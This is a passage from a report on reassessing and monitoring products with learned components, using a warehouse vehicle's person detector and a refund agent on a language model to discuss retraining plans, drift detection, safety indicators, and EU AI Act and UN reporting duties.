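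| Version 3.4 misses, per 10,000 | 4 | 20 | 4.3 |

The summary shows a small overall gain but not the fourfold increase in danger for workers who crouch. Ferrario defends it on the grounds that separate limits would set off too many alarms, and compares it to star ratings for cars. A summary may suit a buyer comparing products, but for reassessment, a breach of the limit for any one posture should be enough to stop the release.

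The theory of identity is also less necessary than Ferrario suggests. An assessor can ask whether the old evidence still supports each claim about the new version without deciding whether it is the same system. The answer can differ between claims, so the detector may need a full retest even if the brakes need none. Ferrario's demand for a written profile, with metrics and thresholds set before anyone argues over a particular update, is still worth keeping. It would have given the hospital and the provider something to check. It would also help with copies that run side by side, since the twelve institutions may by now have twelve different systems under one name.

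### When releases outrun the evidence

The warehouse fleet encounters people 125,000 times a month. If the scanner fails independently of the detector, the test needs 4,500 encounters, which fits easily within a month. If the two share a cause of failure, the test needs 450,000 encounters, which would take 450,000 / 125,000 = 3.6 months even if the provider could count every encounter in the fleet's ordinary work.

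By then the engineers would have released three more versions. Each version would have been in service for one month and had 125,000 encounters. Even if it missed nobody, the rule of three would only show that its miss rate was below 24 in a million, and the limit is 6.7 in a million. No version would stay in service long enough to meet the requirement, and combining the months would not help, because each month's data would come from a different detector.

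The provider can release a version every four months, test with more vehicles, or add a safeguard that shortens the test. The safeguard is usually the best option because it also allows frequent updates.

New weights can also run in the background. Each vehicle's computer feeds its images to both versions, but only version 3.3 can brake. This tests version 3.4 on real warehouse scenes without relying on it to protect anyone. It does not shorten the 3.6 months, and it does not record people whom both versions and the scanner miss.

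### Which evidence carries over

According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. These aspects are often easy to identify for a mechanical part. But retraining a detector can change its output for any image, so the provider needs a separate argument for reusing each piece of earlier evidence.

| Evidence for version 3.3 | Does it hold for version 3.4? | What would defeat the argument |
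|---|---|---|
| Brake tests with a full load | Yes, because the weights do not affect the brakes | A higher speed or a heavier load |
| Scanner trials in dust | Yes, for the scanner on its own | A different scanner or mounting |
| Timing of detection | Yes, after a short check, if the network has the same size and runs on the same computer | A changed network or another program on the computer |
| Audit of the labelling team | Yes, if the team and its instructions are the same | A new labelling supplier |
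| Share of missed people whom the scanner catches | No, because version 3.4 misses different people | |
| The detector's miss rate | No, unless a comparison links the two versions | Differences in the people each version misses |

The fifth row is easy to overlook. The provider may have shown that the scanner caught 300 out of 300 people whom version 3.3 missed. If version 3.4 mostly misses people in reflective jackets, which can also dazzle the scanner, that result no longer applies, even if the detector's own miss rate has fallen.

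For the miss rate itself, there is a way to reuse some of the old evidence. Anyone whom version 3.4 misses was either missed by version 3.3 too, or found by it. So:

miss rate of 3.4 ≤ miss rate of 3.3 + rate at which 3.4 misses people whom 3.3 found

The provider can measure the last term by replaying recorded encounters through the new version, which takes hours instead of months. Suppose it divides the limit of 6.7 in a million equally between the two terms. Version 3.3 must then complete 900,000 encounters without a miss, a test that is needed only once, and version 3.4 must find everyone whom version 3.3 found in 900,000 recordings. Each result gives 95% confidence that its term is within its half of the limit, so the provider can be at least 90% confident that both are.

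The fleet would need 7.2 months to record this much evidence, but the provider can then reuse the recordings to test later versions. As with any fixed test set, engineers must never train on them and should replace some every month. Replay is valid only up to the moment when version 3.3 braked, because the recording can't show what the camera would have seen if the vehicle had kept moving at full speed. The provider should therefore count any report from version 3.4 after that moment as a miss.

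Comparing individual answers matters because two versions with the same average error rate can make different errors. Each may miss ten people in 100,000, for example, without missing any of the same ones. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists comparing individual answers as one way to measure how far a modification has changed a general-purpose model, along with comparing overall capability and using indirect measures of the modification process. Indirect measures take little effort, but they may not reflect the harm done, since a short retraining on a few thousand badly labelled images can do more harm than a long one on good data.

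### A change plan for the warehouse detector

If the notified body accepts the safety case's assumption about dust, 9,000 trials in dusty air are enough for each version, and the provider can put monthly retraining under a plan like this one:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Version 3.3, with its weights, settings and test records |
| Allowed changes | New weights for the same network, trained with added images from the same camera model, within the assessed operating conditions |
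| Excluded changes | A different network, camera or base model; higher speeds; loading docks; any setting that makes the detector report fewer people |
| Data check | A second team relabels 300 random images and 300 of crouching or seated people, and finds errors in no more than 2% of either set |
| Release test | 9,000 new trials in dusty air without a miss, a separate limit for each posture, and replay against version 3.3 |
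| Decision | A safety manager outside the development team; a version that fails stays in the laboratory, and nobody tests it again in the hope of a better result |
| Installation | Five vehicles for a week, then the fleet; version 3.3 stays on board so that staff can restore it |
| End of the plan | After one year, or after any injury, an assessor examines the current version in full |

The trials take 300 hours, or about four days with three vehicles working day and night. The provider has to stage them because only 1,250 of the fleet's monthly encounters are dusty. The week on five vehicles adds about 1,500 encounters, enough to expose only a gross fault, such as a detector that misses 1 person in 500.

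Monthly retraining will not produce monthly releases under this plan. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 in dust is well within the limit of 3.3 in 10,000, but it has only a 41% chance of completing 9,000 trials without a miss. On average, about five of the year's twelve versions would reach customers. If the plan instead allowed one miss in 14,400 trials, the chance of passing would rise to 58%. The plan must name one of these tests in advance, because managers who have promised customers a monthly update will be tempted to choose after seeing the results.

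Every new version is compared with version 3.3, not with the previous month's version. If the plan instead allowed each version to miss up to 5% more people than its predecessor, twelve releases could all pass and the miss rate could still rise to 1.05¹², or 1.8, times the original. The yearly assessment is a second check against this accumulation, and against the risk that a weak version passes one of the year's twelve comparisons by luck.

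The week-long trial on five vehicles also raises a legal question. Schnurr notes that testing an updated version within a live service may count as research or as deployment, and deployment could trigger the rules on substantial modification. For machinery and the other products in Section B, the amended Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute allows but does not require member states to create frameworks for testing high-risk AI in real conditions, under a testing plan agreed with an authority. The provider should therefore complete the release test first, so that the five vehicles carry a version that already meets the plan.

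The records usually show when a plan is going wrong. If no version has ever failed, the tests are probably too easy or the engineers are not recording failures. If a vehicle runs weights that do not appear in the release log, updates are reaching customers outside the plan.

### Certifying the process or the version

Some people would go further and certify the way a provider makes and tests updates, instead of each update. They argue that reassessing each update delays safety improvements. Suppose version 3.3 misses 150 people a year and the engineers have a version that would find most of them. During a 3.6-month wait for evidence, the fleet misses another 45 people. A rule meant to protect workers then keeps them dependent on a worse detector. Supporters can also argue that an assessor learns more about future versions by examining the labelling, the release tests and the power to reject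 a version than by examining a single version.

The FDA explored this idea from 2017 to 2022 in a pilot with nine companies. It wanted to evaluate a software developer's organisation first and then review its products more lightly. It concluded that this would require new legislation. The plans that Congress authorised in 2022 are more modest, since they limit the maker to listed changes in one device.

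Those who want to certify each version reply that a sound process can still produce a bad detector, and a vehicle with a bad detector can hit someone. A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all we know about a process is that its twelve releases so far were good, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods gives a 13 in 14 chance that the next release will be good, which leaves a 7% risk that it won't be. To bring the risk down to 1%, the provider would need 98 good releases in a row, or more than eight years of monthly updates. Delay is also less harmful than it looks if the provider can limit the danger from the known fault in the meantime, for example by slowing the vehicles in aisles where staff crouch.

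The second argument is stronger for products that can kill, but it does not require a notified body to repeat its whole assessment every month. The body can certify the process for testing each version, and the provider can run that process on every version and keep the results for inspection. The warehouse plan works this way, and it depends on a release test that can finish before the next release. If the test needs 450,000 encounters and can't finish in time, the provider would have a certified process but not the evidence about the product, so it should release less often.

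### Learning in use

Neither kind of certificate can cover a detector that keeps learning inside the vehicle, because each version is replaced before an assessor could test it. Suppose the detector in each of the 100 vehicles adjusts its weights after every shift. With 25 working days a month, the fleet runs through 2,500 versions a month, and each version encounters 50 people before it is replaced. If a version misses none of the 50, the rule of three shows only that it misses fewer than 6 people in 100.

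Certifying the process fails for a different reason. In monthly retraining, people choose the images, check the labels and can reject the result, but a vehicle that learns by itself trains on whatever happens in the warehouse, which the provider doesn't control. If the detector misses a kneeling worker and the scanner doesn't react either, the vehicle may treat the scene as another example of an empty aisle and become more likely to repeat the mistake. Loose plastic that triggers the scanner could train it to make the opposite error and detect a person who isn't there.

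The EU exemption for learning systems does not remove this difficulty, since it covers only changes that the provider determined in advance. A provider can meet that condition by limiting what the system may learn. For example, the vehicle could adjust only the brightness of its camera image, within a fixed range. Testers could then try the detector at both ends of the range and at many points between, and a simple program could block any value outside it. But if the vehicle can change millions of the detector's weights, nobody can list the detectors that might result, let alone test them.

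The warehouse provider loses little by forbidding such learning, because the vehicles can still save difficult images and send them to the retraining team. The team can label the images and use them to train the next version, which has to pass the release test.

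## Monitoring the product in service

A detector whose weights never change can still become dangerous if its operating conditions drift, for example when staff get new jackets, lamps dim, or a supervisor reroutes vehicles down a busier aisle. In the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience with a product in use to find out whether it needs immediate correction. The warehouse provider does this by checking whether the claims in its safety case are still true.

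### What to watch and who has the data

No single party sees everything the provider needs to know.

| What the provider needs to know | Who has the information | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the detector missed | The vehicles, which save an image when only the scanner reacts | Nobody looks at the images |
| Light and dust in the aisles | Sensors on the vehicles and walls | A sensor sticks at its last reading |
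| New uniforms, shelving or shifts | The warehouse operator | The operator doesn't know that they matter |
| Close calls | Floor staff | Staff fear blame, or never hear what came of a report |
| Changes to a base model or part | The supplier | The contract does not require notice |

The AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The coming AI rules for machinery need not include these duties, which are in Article 26, so the warehouse provider should write them into its sales contracts. The contracts should also forbid managers from using the saved images to judge individual workers, because that use has legal consequences and staff who expect it will stop reporting close calls.

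Where relevant, monitoring under the Act must cover how a system interacts with other AI systems (SpringLex, 2024). This is hard when the systems come from different companies. For example, when one vendor's risk score sets another vendor's alarms in a hospital, only the hospital holds both sets of records.

### Counting near misses

If the scanner fails independently of the detector, the detector may miss up to 6.7 people in 10,000, or about 83 in the fleet's 125,000 monthly encounters. The scanner stops the vehicle for nearly all of these people, and each stop produces an image.

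| | Detector at its limit | Miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Misses that the scanner catches, per month | 83 | 167 |
| Misses that the scanner catches, per six-day week | 20 | 40 |
| Injury collisions | One in ten years | One in five years |

Weekly counts vary by chance, so the provider needs a rule for when to investigate. If it investigates any week with 33 or more misses, a detector whose miss rate is at the limit will trigger a false alarm about once every four years. If that rate doubles, there is an 88% chance of an alarm in the first full week and about a 99% chance within two.

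A provider would learn almost nothing from injuries in that time. Even after ten years at the doubled rate, there is a 14% chance that nobody has been hurt. At the permitted rate, there is a 26% chance of two or more injuries in the same period. If the provider waits for accidents, it could therefore run a deteriorating detector for ten years without knowing it.

A problem confined to one shift or area may not be apparent in the total. Suppose a fifth of the encounters happen at night, and new lamps raise the misses on that shift from 17 a month to 33. The monthly total rises only from 83 to 100, which chance could easily explain. The provider should therefore keep separate counts by shift, aisle, posture and clothing. It should also count each site separately because, as Ferrario points out, monitoring results from one copy of a system do not automatically apply to another.

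Near-miss counts are a good guide to injuries only while the safeguard still catches what the detector misses. Suppose 20 of the 83 people whom the detector misses each month start wearing a jacket that also dazzles the scanner. The scanner no longer stops for them, so the near-miss count drops from 83 to 63. This looks like an improvement, although 20 people a month now have to get out of the way themselves.

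The provider should therefore investigate unexplained falls as well as rises. It also needs a source of information that does not depend on either sensor, such as a contact bumper, staff reports, or fixed cameras above some aisles. If there are twenty double failures a month in 125,000 encounters, cameras that cover a twentieth of the encounters would record about one a month.

### Drift tests and late answers

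The correct answer, which engineers call the ground truth, is available unusually soon in the warehouse. The scanner reacts within a second, and a labeller can confirm from the image whether it reacted to a person or to loose plastic. In many other products, the ground truth arrives late or never. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A hospital can check a scan that its software flagged by taking a biopsy, but a tumour that the software missed may not be found for a year or more. Even in the warehouse, a warning that takes two weeks would take six if labelling fell four weeks behind.

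While they wait, engineers can test whether the inputs have changed. A common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares recent images with a reference set from the time of the assessment. To test for a change in brightness, the engineers calculate the share of each set that is darker than each brightness level. The test result is the largest gap between the two shares at any level. With 1,000 independent images in each set, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100,000 in each set, the threshold drops to about 0.6 points.

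With very large samples, the test can therefore flag changes too small to affect the detector, such as slightly longer evenings. With small samples, it can miss rare but dangerous changes. For example, if 1% of people start wearing hooded coats, no share can move by more than one percentage point, which is too little to detect with 1,000 images.

How well a test detects drift also depends on what it compares. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tried several ways of detecting shifts in image data, and generally got the best results by testing the outputs of a trained classifier instead of the raw pixels. Kore and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-rays from before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Drift tests detected the new disease although the model's measured performance hardly changed, and their success depended heavily on sample size. A drift alarm is therefore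 a reason to measure performance soon, but it does not prove that performance has fallen.

### Monitors that restrict the product

A runtime monitor checks conditions while the product is working and limits what the product may do. For example, the vehicle's light sensor stops the vehicle below 100 lux. A dust sensor could instead halve the speed to 1 metre per second, which would cut the stopping distance from 1.6 metres to 0.3 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.55 metres. Both are ordinary devices that engineers can specify and test in the usual way.

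Some monitors compare each camera image with the training images and react to anything unfamiliar. They can catch conditions that nobody listed, but they also react to harmless novelties. If such a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the fleet's 5,000 daily encounters, vehicles slow down unnecessarily 50 times a day, and managers will soon want to switch it off. The monitor can also fail in the same conditions as the detector, especially if it uses the same network.

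A monitor can fail without anyone noticing, because a broken sensor and a month without events both produce an empty log. Staff can test the monitor every month by dimming the lights in one aisle and confirming that a vehicle stops there.

The provider also has to decide what happens after the monitor intervenes. A vehicle that stops in a dark aisle may block an escape route, and someone must decide when it can move again. The UN's rules on automated driving leave a similar question open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting faults that the United Kingdom listed in October 2026 include the lack of any provision for switching a system back on once a fault has cleared.

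### Indicators tied to claims

Measurements are of little use unless someone has decided what should change in response to them. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, addresses this by attaching safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means the claim may be false.

The warehouse safety case assumes that the scanner fails only in dust. About 1,250 of the fleet's monthly encounters are dusty, so its indicators might look like this:

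| Claim or assumption | Indicator | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 encounter in 100 is dusty | Dust readings during encounters | More than 1% in any month |
| Only dust impairs the scanner | People whom the detector sees inside the scanner's zone but the scanner does not register | One confirmed case in clean air |
| In dust, the detector misses at most 3.3 people in 10,000 | Dusty encounters in which only the scanner reacts | Three cases in a month |
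| The vehicle stops in time for people it has detected | Distance from detection to standstill | Any stop longer than 1.8 metres |
| Supervisors do not restart vehicles into people | Vehicles that brake for a person within 3 seconds of a restart | Any case |

In the second row, the detector is used to check the scanner, the reverse of the usual comparison. This check would reveal the problem with the dazzling jacket the first time a wearer stood in front of a vehicle whose detector worked. In the third row, a detector at its limit would produce about 0.4 misses a month in dust, so three in one month would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

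When an indicator crosses its threshold, the provider should mark the claim as unsupported and trace which other claims depend on it. If the dust readings reach 2%, double failures use up their allowance twice as fast, even if neither sensor has degraded. The provider can slow the vehicles in dusty aisles the same day and then either clean the air or collect evidence for a stricter limit on the detector.

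Monitoring too many indicators causes frequent false alarms. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, 18% of weeks will have at least one. Staff may then raise the thresholds to stop the alarms. An assessor can find this by comparing the dates of threshold changes with the dates of breaches.

### Serious incidents under EU law

Under the AI Act, the provider must base its monitoring on a written plan and keep that plan in the technical documentation. Legislators originally wanted the Commission to fix the plan's contents in a binding act by February 2026. Under the amended Act, the Commission only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027 (European Union). Providers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III will then have three months to apply the guidance before the high-risk rules apply to them.

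Some harms also require a report to the national authority. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of these terms are vague.

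artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines:

| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These deadlines are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link is at least reasonably likely or, after a death, as soon as it suspects one. It can send an incomplete report first. The period can start when the user of the system learns of the incident, so a user that takes 12 days to call the provider may leave it only three days to report. The sales contract should require the user to call within a day.

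The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. After a collision, a retraining team will instinctively want to send out better weights, which could overwrite the evidence. The provider should first copy the vehicle's weights, settings and images, and keep that vehicle out of service.

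The 83 monthly near misses fall outside this duty because none of them leads to harm. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. These are reportable only if one of the listed harms follows. Authorities will therefore learn that a detector is getting worse only after someone is hurt, unless the provider tells them voluntarily. The European Commission also published a draft reporting template and consulted on both documents until November 2025, three months after the Act's deadline for the guidance.

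It is debatable whether these duties already apply. The amendments postponed the Act's classification rule and requirements for high-risk systems, but not its chapter on monitoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that the duties have covered products under Section A of Annex I since 2 August 2026. The opposite reading seems stronger, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies, and the amended Act exempts most systems sold before then unless their design changes significantly. The question does not arise for machinery, because the delegated acts that must reflect these duties need not apply until August 2028.

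Even before then, general product law requires makers, including the warehouse provider, to correct dangerous products and inform the authorities, and national law requires employers to report serious accidents at work.

### Reporting under the UN rules on automated driving

The UN rules go further than the AI Act because manufacturers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences" and vehicles will have to record safety data (Connected Automated Driving). EU law on fully automated vehicles already specifies which in-service data manufacturers must give to approval authorities (EUR-Lex). The UN regulation is not yet in force, but its drafting papers show where it may be weak.

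Deciding what should trigger a recording is difficult. Associations of vehicle makers and suppliers warned that in heavy vehicles, a trigger based on sudden deceleration is too sensitive for storing data over several months (GlobalAutoRegs). Vehicles in the warehouse have the same problem. If a vehicle saves video at every hard stop, it may fill its memory with stops caused by loose plastic and overwrite the video of a near miss.

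The definitions are also unsettled. The United Kingdom complained that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent and that the reporting templates contain undefined units and conflicting ways of describing damage. Two manufacturers could therefore report the same event differently. The European Commission has proposed objective criteria for each class of occurrence and an explicit process for moving from findings to corrective action and a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs).

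Proposed guidance would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but would not require a corrective action each time (GlobalAutoRegs). This is reasonable because some events have no remedy whose benefits outweigh its risks. But the guidance would also let a manufacturer close every case without changing anything, so an authority should review a sample of the closed cases.

The Commission also wants manufacturers to track leading indicators, which measure warning signs such as near misses, alongside lagging ones such as crashes. It presented a test of such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of ordinary American drivers. Given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and the time to collision would do so 83.2% of the time, compared with 50% for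 guessing. But crashes are so rare that most alerts from such a measure would be false. The data also came from human drivers, who may get into trouble in different ways from software.

### What recalls and adverse-event reports show

American medical devices provide the best evidence of how monitoring works in practice. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before release missed faults that soon appeared in use.

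Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may validate their devices less, or their devices may have more users who find faults. The recall data do not show which explanation is correct, and faults in a device that nobody monitors will not lead to a recall.

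The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 such reports about devices with machine learning. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of them. Problems in how people used the device were much rarer but about four times as likely to affect a patient. Both results are reasons to monitor the camera, the lighting and the supervisors as closely as the network.

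Many reports contain too little information to be useful. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 and could not tell in another 148. Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found that a few products accounted for nearly all the reports. Most devices had none, which could mean that they were safe, that few people used them, or that nobody reported the problems.

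Under-reporting is an old problem. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The law has since become stricter, but many reports still arrive late. Everhart and colleagues (2025) studied about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports on devices of all kinds and found that 71% met the 30-day deadline, while 9% took more than six months.

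Missing reports can reverse a comparison between products as well as shrink the totals. Suppose one product injures 10 people a year and its users report half the cases, while another injures 40 and its users report a tenth. Each year the database will gain five reports about the safer product and four about the more dangerous one. Learned components probably make underreporting worse, because a doctor who accepts a false "all clear" has no reason to report anything. Babic and colleagues note that the reporting system is designed for malfunctions in particular devices and is poorly suited to a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients. An assessor should therefore never accept "no reported incidents" as evidence of safety without asking how many incidents the system would have recorded.

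### Who can stop the product, and how fast

| Who | What they can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Slow or stop one vehicle | Within a second |
| Warehouse operator | Take vehicles out of use | Minutes |
| Provider | Stop the fleet or restore an earlier version | Minutes to hours, if it prepared for this |
| Certifier or notified body | Suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate | Days to months |
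| National authority | Restrict sales or order a recall | Under the AI Act, it must act within seven days of a serious-incident report |

Suspending a certificate mainly prevents the provider from selling more vehicles. Vehicles already in service keep running unless the scheme or the sales contract requires them to stop.

Authorities have sometimes been slow to act even with clear evidence. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it 135 days after the first crash, only after a second one. Monitoring had identified the risk, but no rule set in advance what level of risk would ground the aircraft.

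California acted faster against Cruise, suspending its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Authorities that depend on a company for data are delayed when the company is slow to share it. A provider can shorten this delay by giving its assessor direct access to the vehicles' safety logs.

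### Certificates that update themselves

To close the gap between a finding and its consequences, some researchers propose keeping the safety case or the certificate permanently up to date. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed dynamic safety cases, in which operational data continually revise the confidence in each claim. *Dynamic certification for autonomous systems* (Bakirtzis et al., 2023) proposes certifying a product for a few uses and settings at first, then widening or narrowing the list as evidence accumulates. A warehouse vehicle might first be certified for walking pace in quiet aisles, and be certified for higher speeds later.

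A continuously updated conformity status is attractive for a product that changes every month. A buyer could check the current status instead of relying on a two-year-old document, and a breach would change that status without waiting for the next audit.

The main objection to a live certificate is that the provider runs the vehicles' software and so controls the data that determine whether it stays certified. It gains more from a faulty sensor than from an accurate one. A live certificate would also have stayed valid in the jacket example, because the count of near misses fell. An operator cannot plan a night shift around a certificate that may lapse at nine and return at ten, and automatic penalties give everyone a reason to suppress alarms. Finally, someone must be accountable for a decision to certify, so it cannot be left to an automatic rule.

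These objections apply more strongly to automatic approval than to automatic restriction. The warehouse insurers could require the vehicles to slow down immediately when an indicator is breached, and require an assessor to examine the cause before anyone restores their speed. A false alarm would then delay some deliveries. Extending the certificate to higher speeds or new aisles should always require a new decision, based partly on data that the provider did not collect.

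## Products built on general-purpose models and agents

The warehouse provider can copy its detector's weights, state what they are for, and test them on one task, detecting whether a person is ahead. Many newer products rely on a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which another company trained for many tasks. Some of these products are agents, AI systems that plan steps and carry them out through software tools with little human involvement.

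Suppose a software company sells a customer service agent to online shops. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, pays refunds and updates account details. The company is the provider. It wrote the agent's instructions and tools, but the language model runs on the model maker's servers. At one large shop, the agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and normally pays out about €30,000.

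### Which earlier steps break

| Step | Warehouse detector | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the operating conditions | Adults in dry, lit aisles | Whatever customers write, in any language |
| Examining the evidence | The provider holds the images, labels and test logs | The model's maker holds the training data and many of the test results |
| Fixing the version | A fingerprint of the weights | A model name, behind which the maker may install something new |
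| Repeating a test | The same image normally gives the same answer | The same message can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in the next |

The provider can list the shops, products and languages it supports, but it can't list everything customers will type. A sample of old conversations is a fair test of how the agent handles ordinary requests until customers learn what it can do and write to it differently. If the test conversations came from a public collection, the model may also have been trained on them, and only the model's maker can check whether it was.

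A change of model is easier to detect. The provider can run the same 500 requests every night and compare the results. A fall from 95% to 90% correct would be too large to attribute to chance. If the model's maker offers dated versions that stay fixed, the provider should use one.

The same test score can mean different things depending on how much an agent's results vary between runs. Suppose two agents each get 90% of requests right when testers run every request once. The first always fails on the same tenth of requests, such as orders paid partly by gift card. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any request. If testers run each request five times, the first agent gets all five right for 90% of requests, and the second for only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The provider can fix the first problem by sending gift-card orders to staff. The second agent's failures follow no such pattern, and a customer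 who makes the same unjustified claim ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong refund, so ordinary software has to count the attempts.

Numerical risk targets also become harder to support. The usual calculation lists every possible harmful event, multiplies each event's frequency by its consequence, and adds the results. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) considers this impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events and some users will adapt to any defence. It recommends engineering methods that don't need probabilities, such as several different filters in a row and a safe state in which a person takes over.

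Hazard analysis works better because the agent has a short list of tools, even though its possible inputs are too many to list. Each use of a tool is a command that analysts can examine with STPA. For example, the agent might change an email address before checking the customer's identity, or repeat a refund because the first confirmation arrived late. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's first task is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

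### What the provider can still limit

| Control | Rule for the refund agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It sees only the current customer's orders and can refund only to the original means of payment | It refunds a customer who was not entitled to the money |
| Transaction limits | At most the price paid, €100 without approval, 120 refunds an hour and €40,000 a day | It makes many small errors |
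| Human approval | Staff approve larger refunds and changes of email address | Staff approve without reading |
| Logging | Every message, tool command, result and model version goes into a log that the agent cannot edit | Nobody reads the log |

These controls work only if they are enforced outside the language model. A model can fail to follow an instruction such as "never refund more than €100", whereas a payment tool can be built to reject any larger amount. Testers can check the tool by requesting refunds of €100.00 and €100.01. Nannini and colleagues also want the limits on an agent's privileges enforced outside the generative model.

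The daily limit caps the shop's loss at €40,000 even if every refund that day is wrong. The provider can state this without knowing the model's error rate, which makes it a stronger claim than a test score. But the limit doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. The provider needs to give them an easy way to reach a person and check refusals regularly. If staff review 300 random refusals and find none wrong, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 refusal in 100 is wrong.

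How well human approval works depends on how much staff have to read. If requests above €100 need approval, and staff receive 100 of them a day and spend three minutes on each, approval takes five hours a day. If a manager lowers the threshold so that 500 requests need approval, it takes 25 hours, and a single clerk will start approving requests without reading them. The provider can measure how often staff catch errors by planting unjustified requests among the real ones. If staff approve half of the planted requests, the provider can count approval in the safety case as stopping only half the agent's errors.

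When an agent issues a wrong refund, the provider has to be able to tell from the log whether the cause was the instructions, a tool, a document the agent read or a new version of the model. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. That is their reading of the law and of draft standards from January 2026, and no court has tested it. Their practical point still holds, because a provider that can't trace a change in behaviour can't decide whether it was a substantial modification.

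### Who owes what to whom in EU law

Under the AI Act, the model's maker has duties for the model, and the agent's provider has separate duties for the system built on it. According to Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service agent that processes refunds is normally subject only to data protection law and the Act's transparency rules. It becomes high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions, for example if the shop lets it decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay later.

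| | Agent that pays refunds | Agent that also decides who may pay later |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, and protect their data | Also meet the high-risk requirements and assess conformity through internal control |
| What the model's maker owes the provider | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limits | Also the information, access and help that the two agree in writing |
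| When the additional duties apply | | From 2 December 2027 |

The refund agent therefore needs no conformity assessment under the Act, although it moves €30,000 a day. The agent's provider can still ask for the underlying model's documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and is not classified as posing systemic risk. The Act reserves that classification for the most capable models.

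The July 2026 amendments strengthened the position of providers of high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend the cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text includes "AI model" among the things a supplier may provide under a written agreement, and allows fines for breaching the cooperation duties (European Union). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies.

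Written agreements work better for a chain of two companies than for an agent. If the pay-later agent consults a search engine, the search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), written shortly before the amendments became law, proposes that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should owe the duty. Each of them would then collect what it needs from its own suppliers.

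This is workable, because a provider often cannot identify everyone further up the chain. But a provider that rents the model through a cloud platform would have no claim on the model's maker, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely doesn't specify what the maker owes the platform. A maker could avoid the duty by selling only through intermediaries. Until the Commission settles this, the provider should have the platform promise in their contract to obtain the maker's test results, notices of known faults and warnings of changes.

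Suppliers also have reasons to limit the information they share. Schnurr argues that each request should serve a specific legal obligation, and that a provider may ask for more information about a component that has more influence on the system's risks. If the information is a trade secret, a trusted third party could check it and pass on only the result. For example, it could check whether the provider's test conversations appear in the model's training data without showing either company the other's files. The companies can agree to this by contract, although the Act does not provide for it.

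If one company makes both the model and the agent, the amendments give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, exclusive power to supervise the system. Exceptions include regulated products and some systems from financial institutions. Notified bodies must now state whether their designation covers generative AI and whether it covers emerging technologies such as agents. This requirement affects only the minority of products that need a notified body.

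### The Code of Practice in place of a standard

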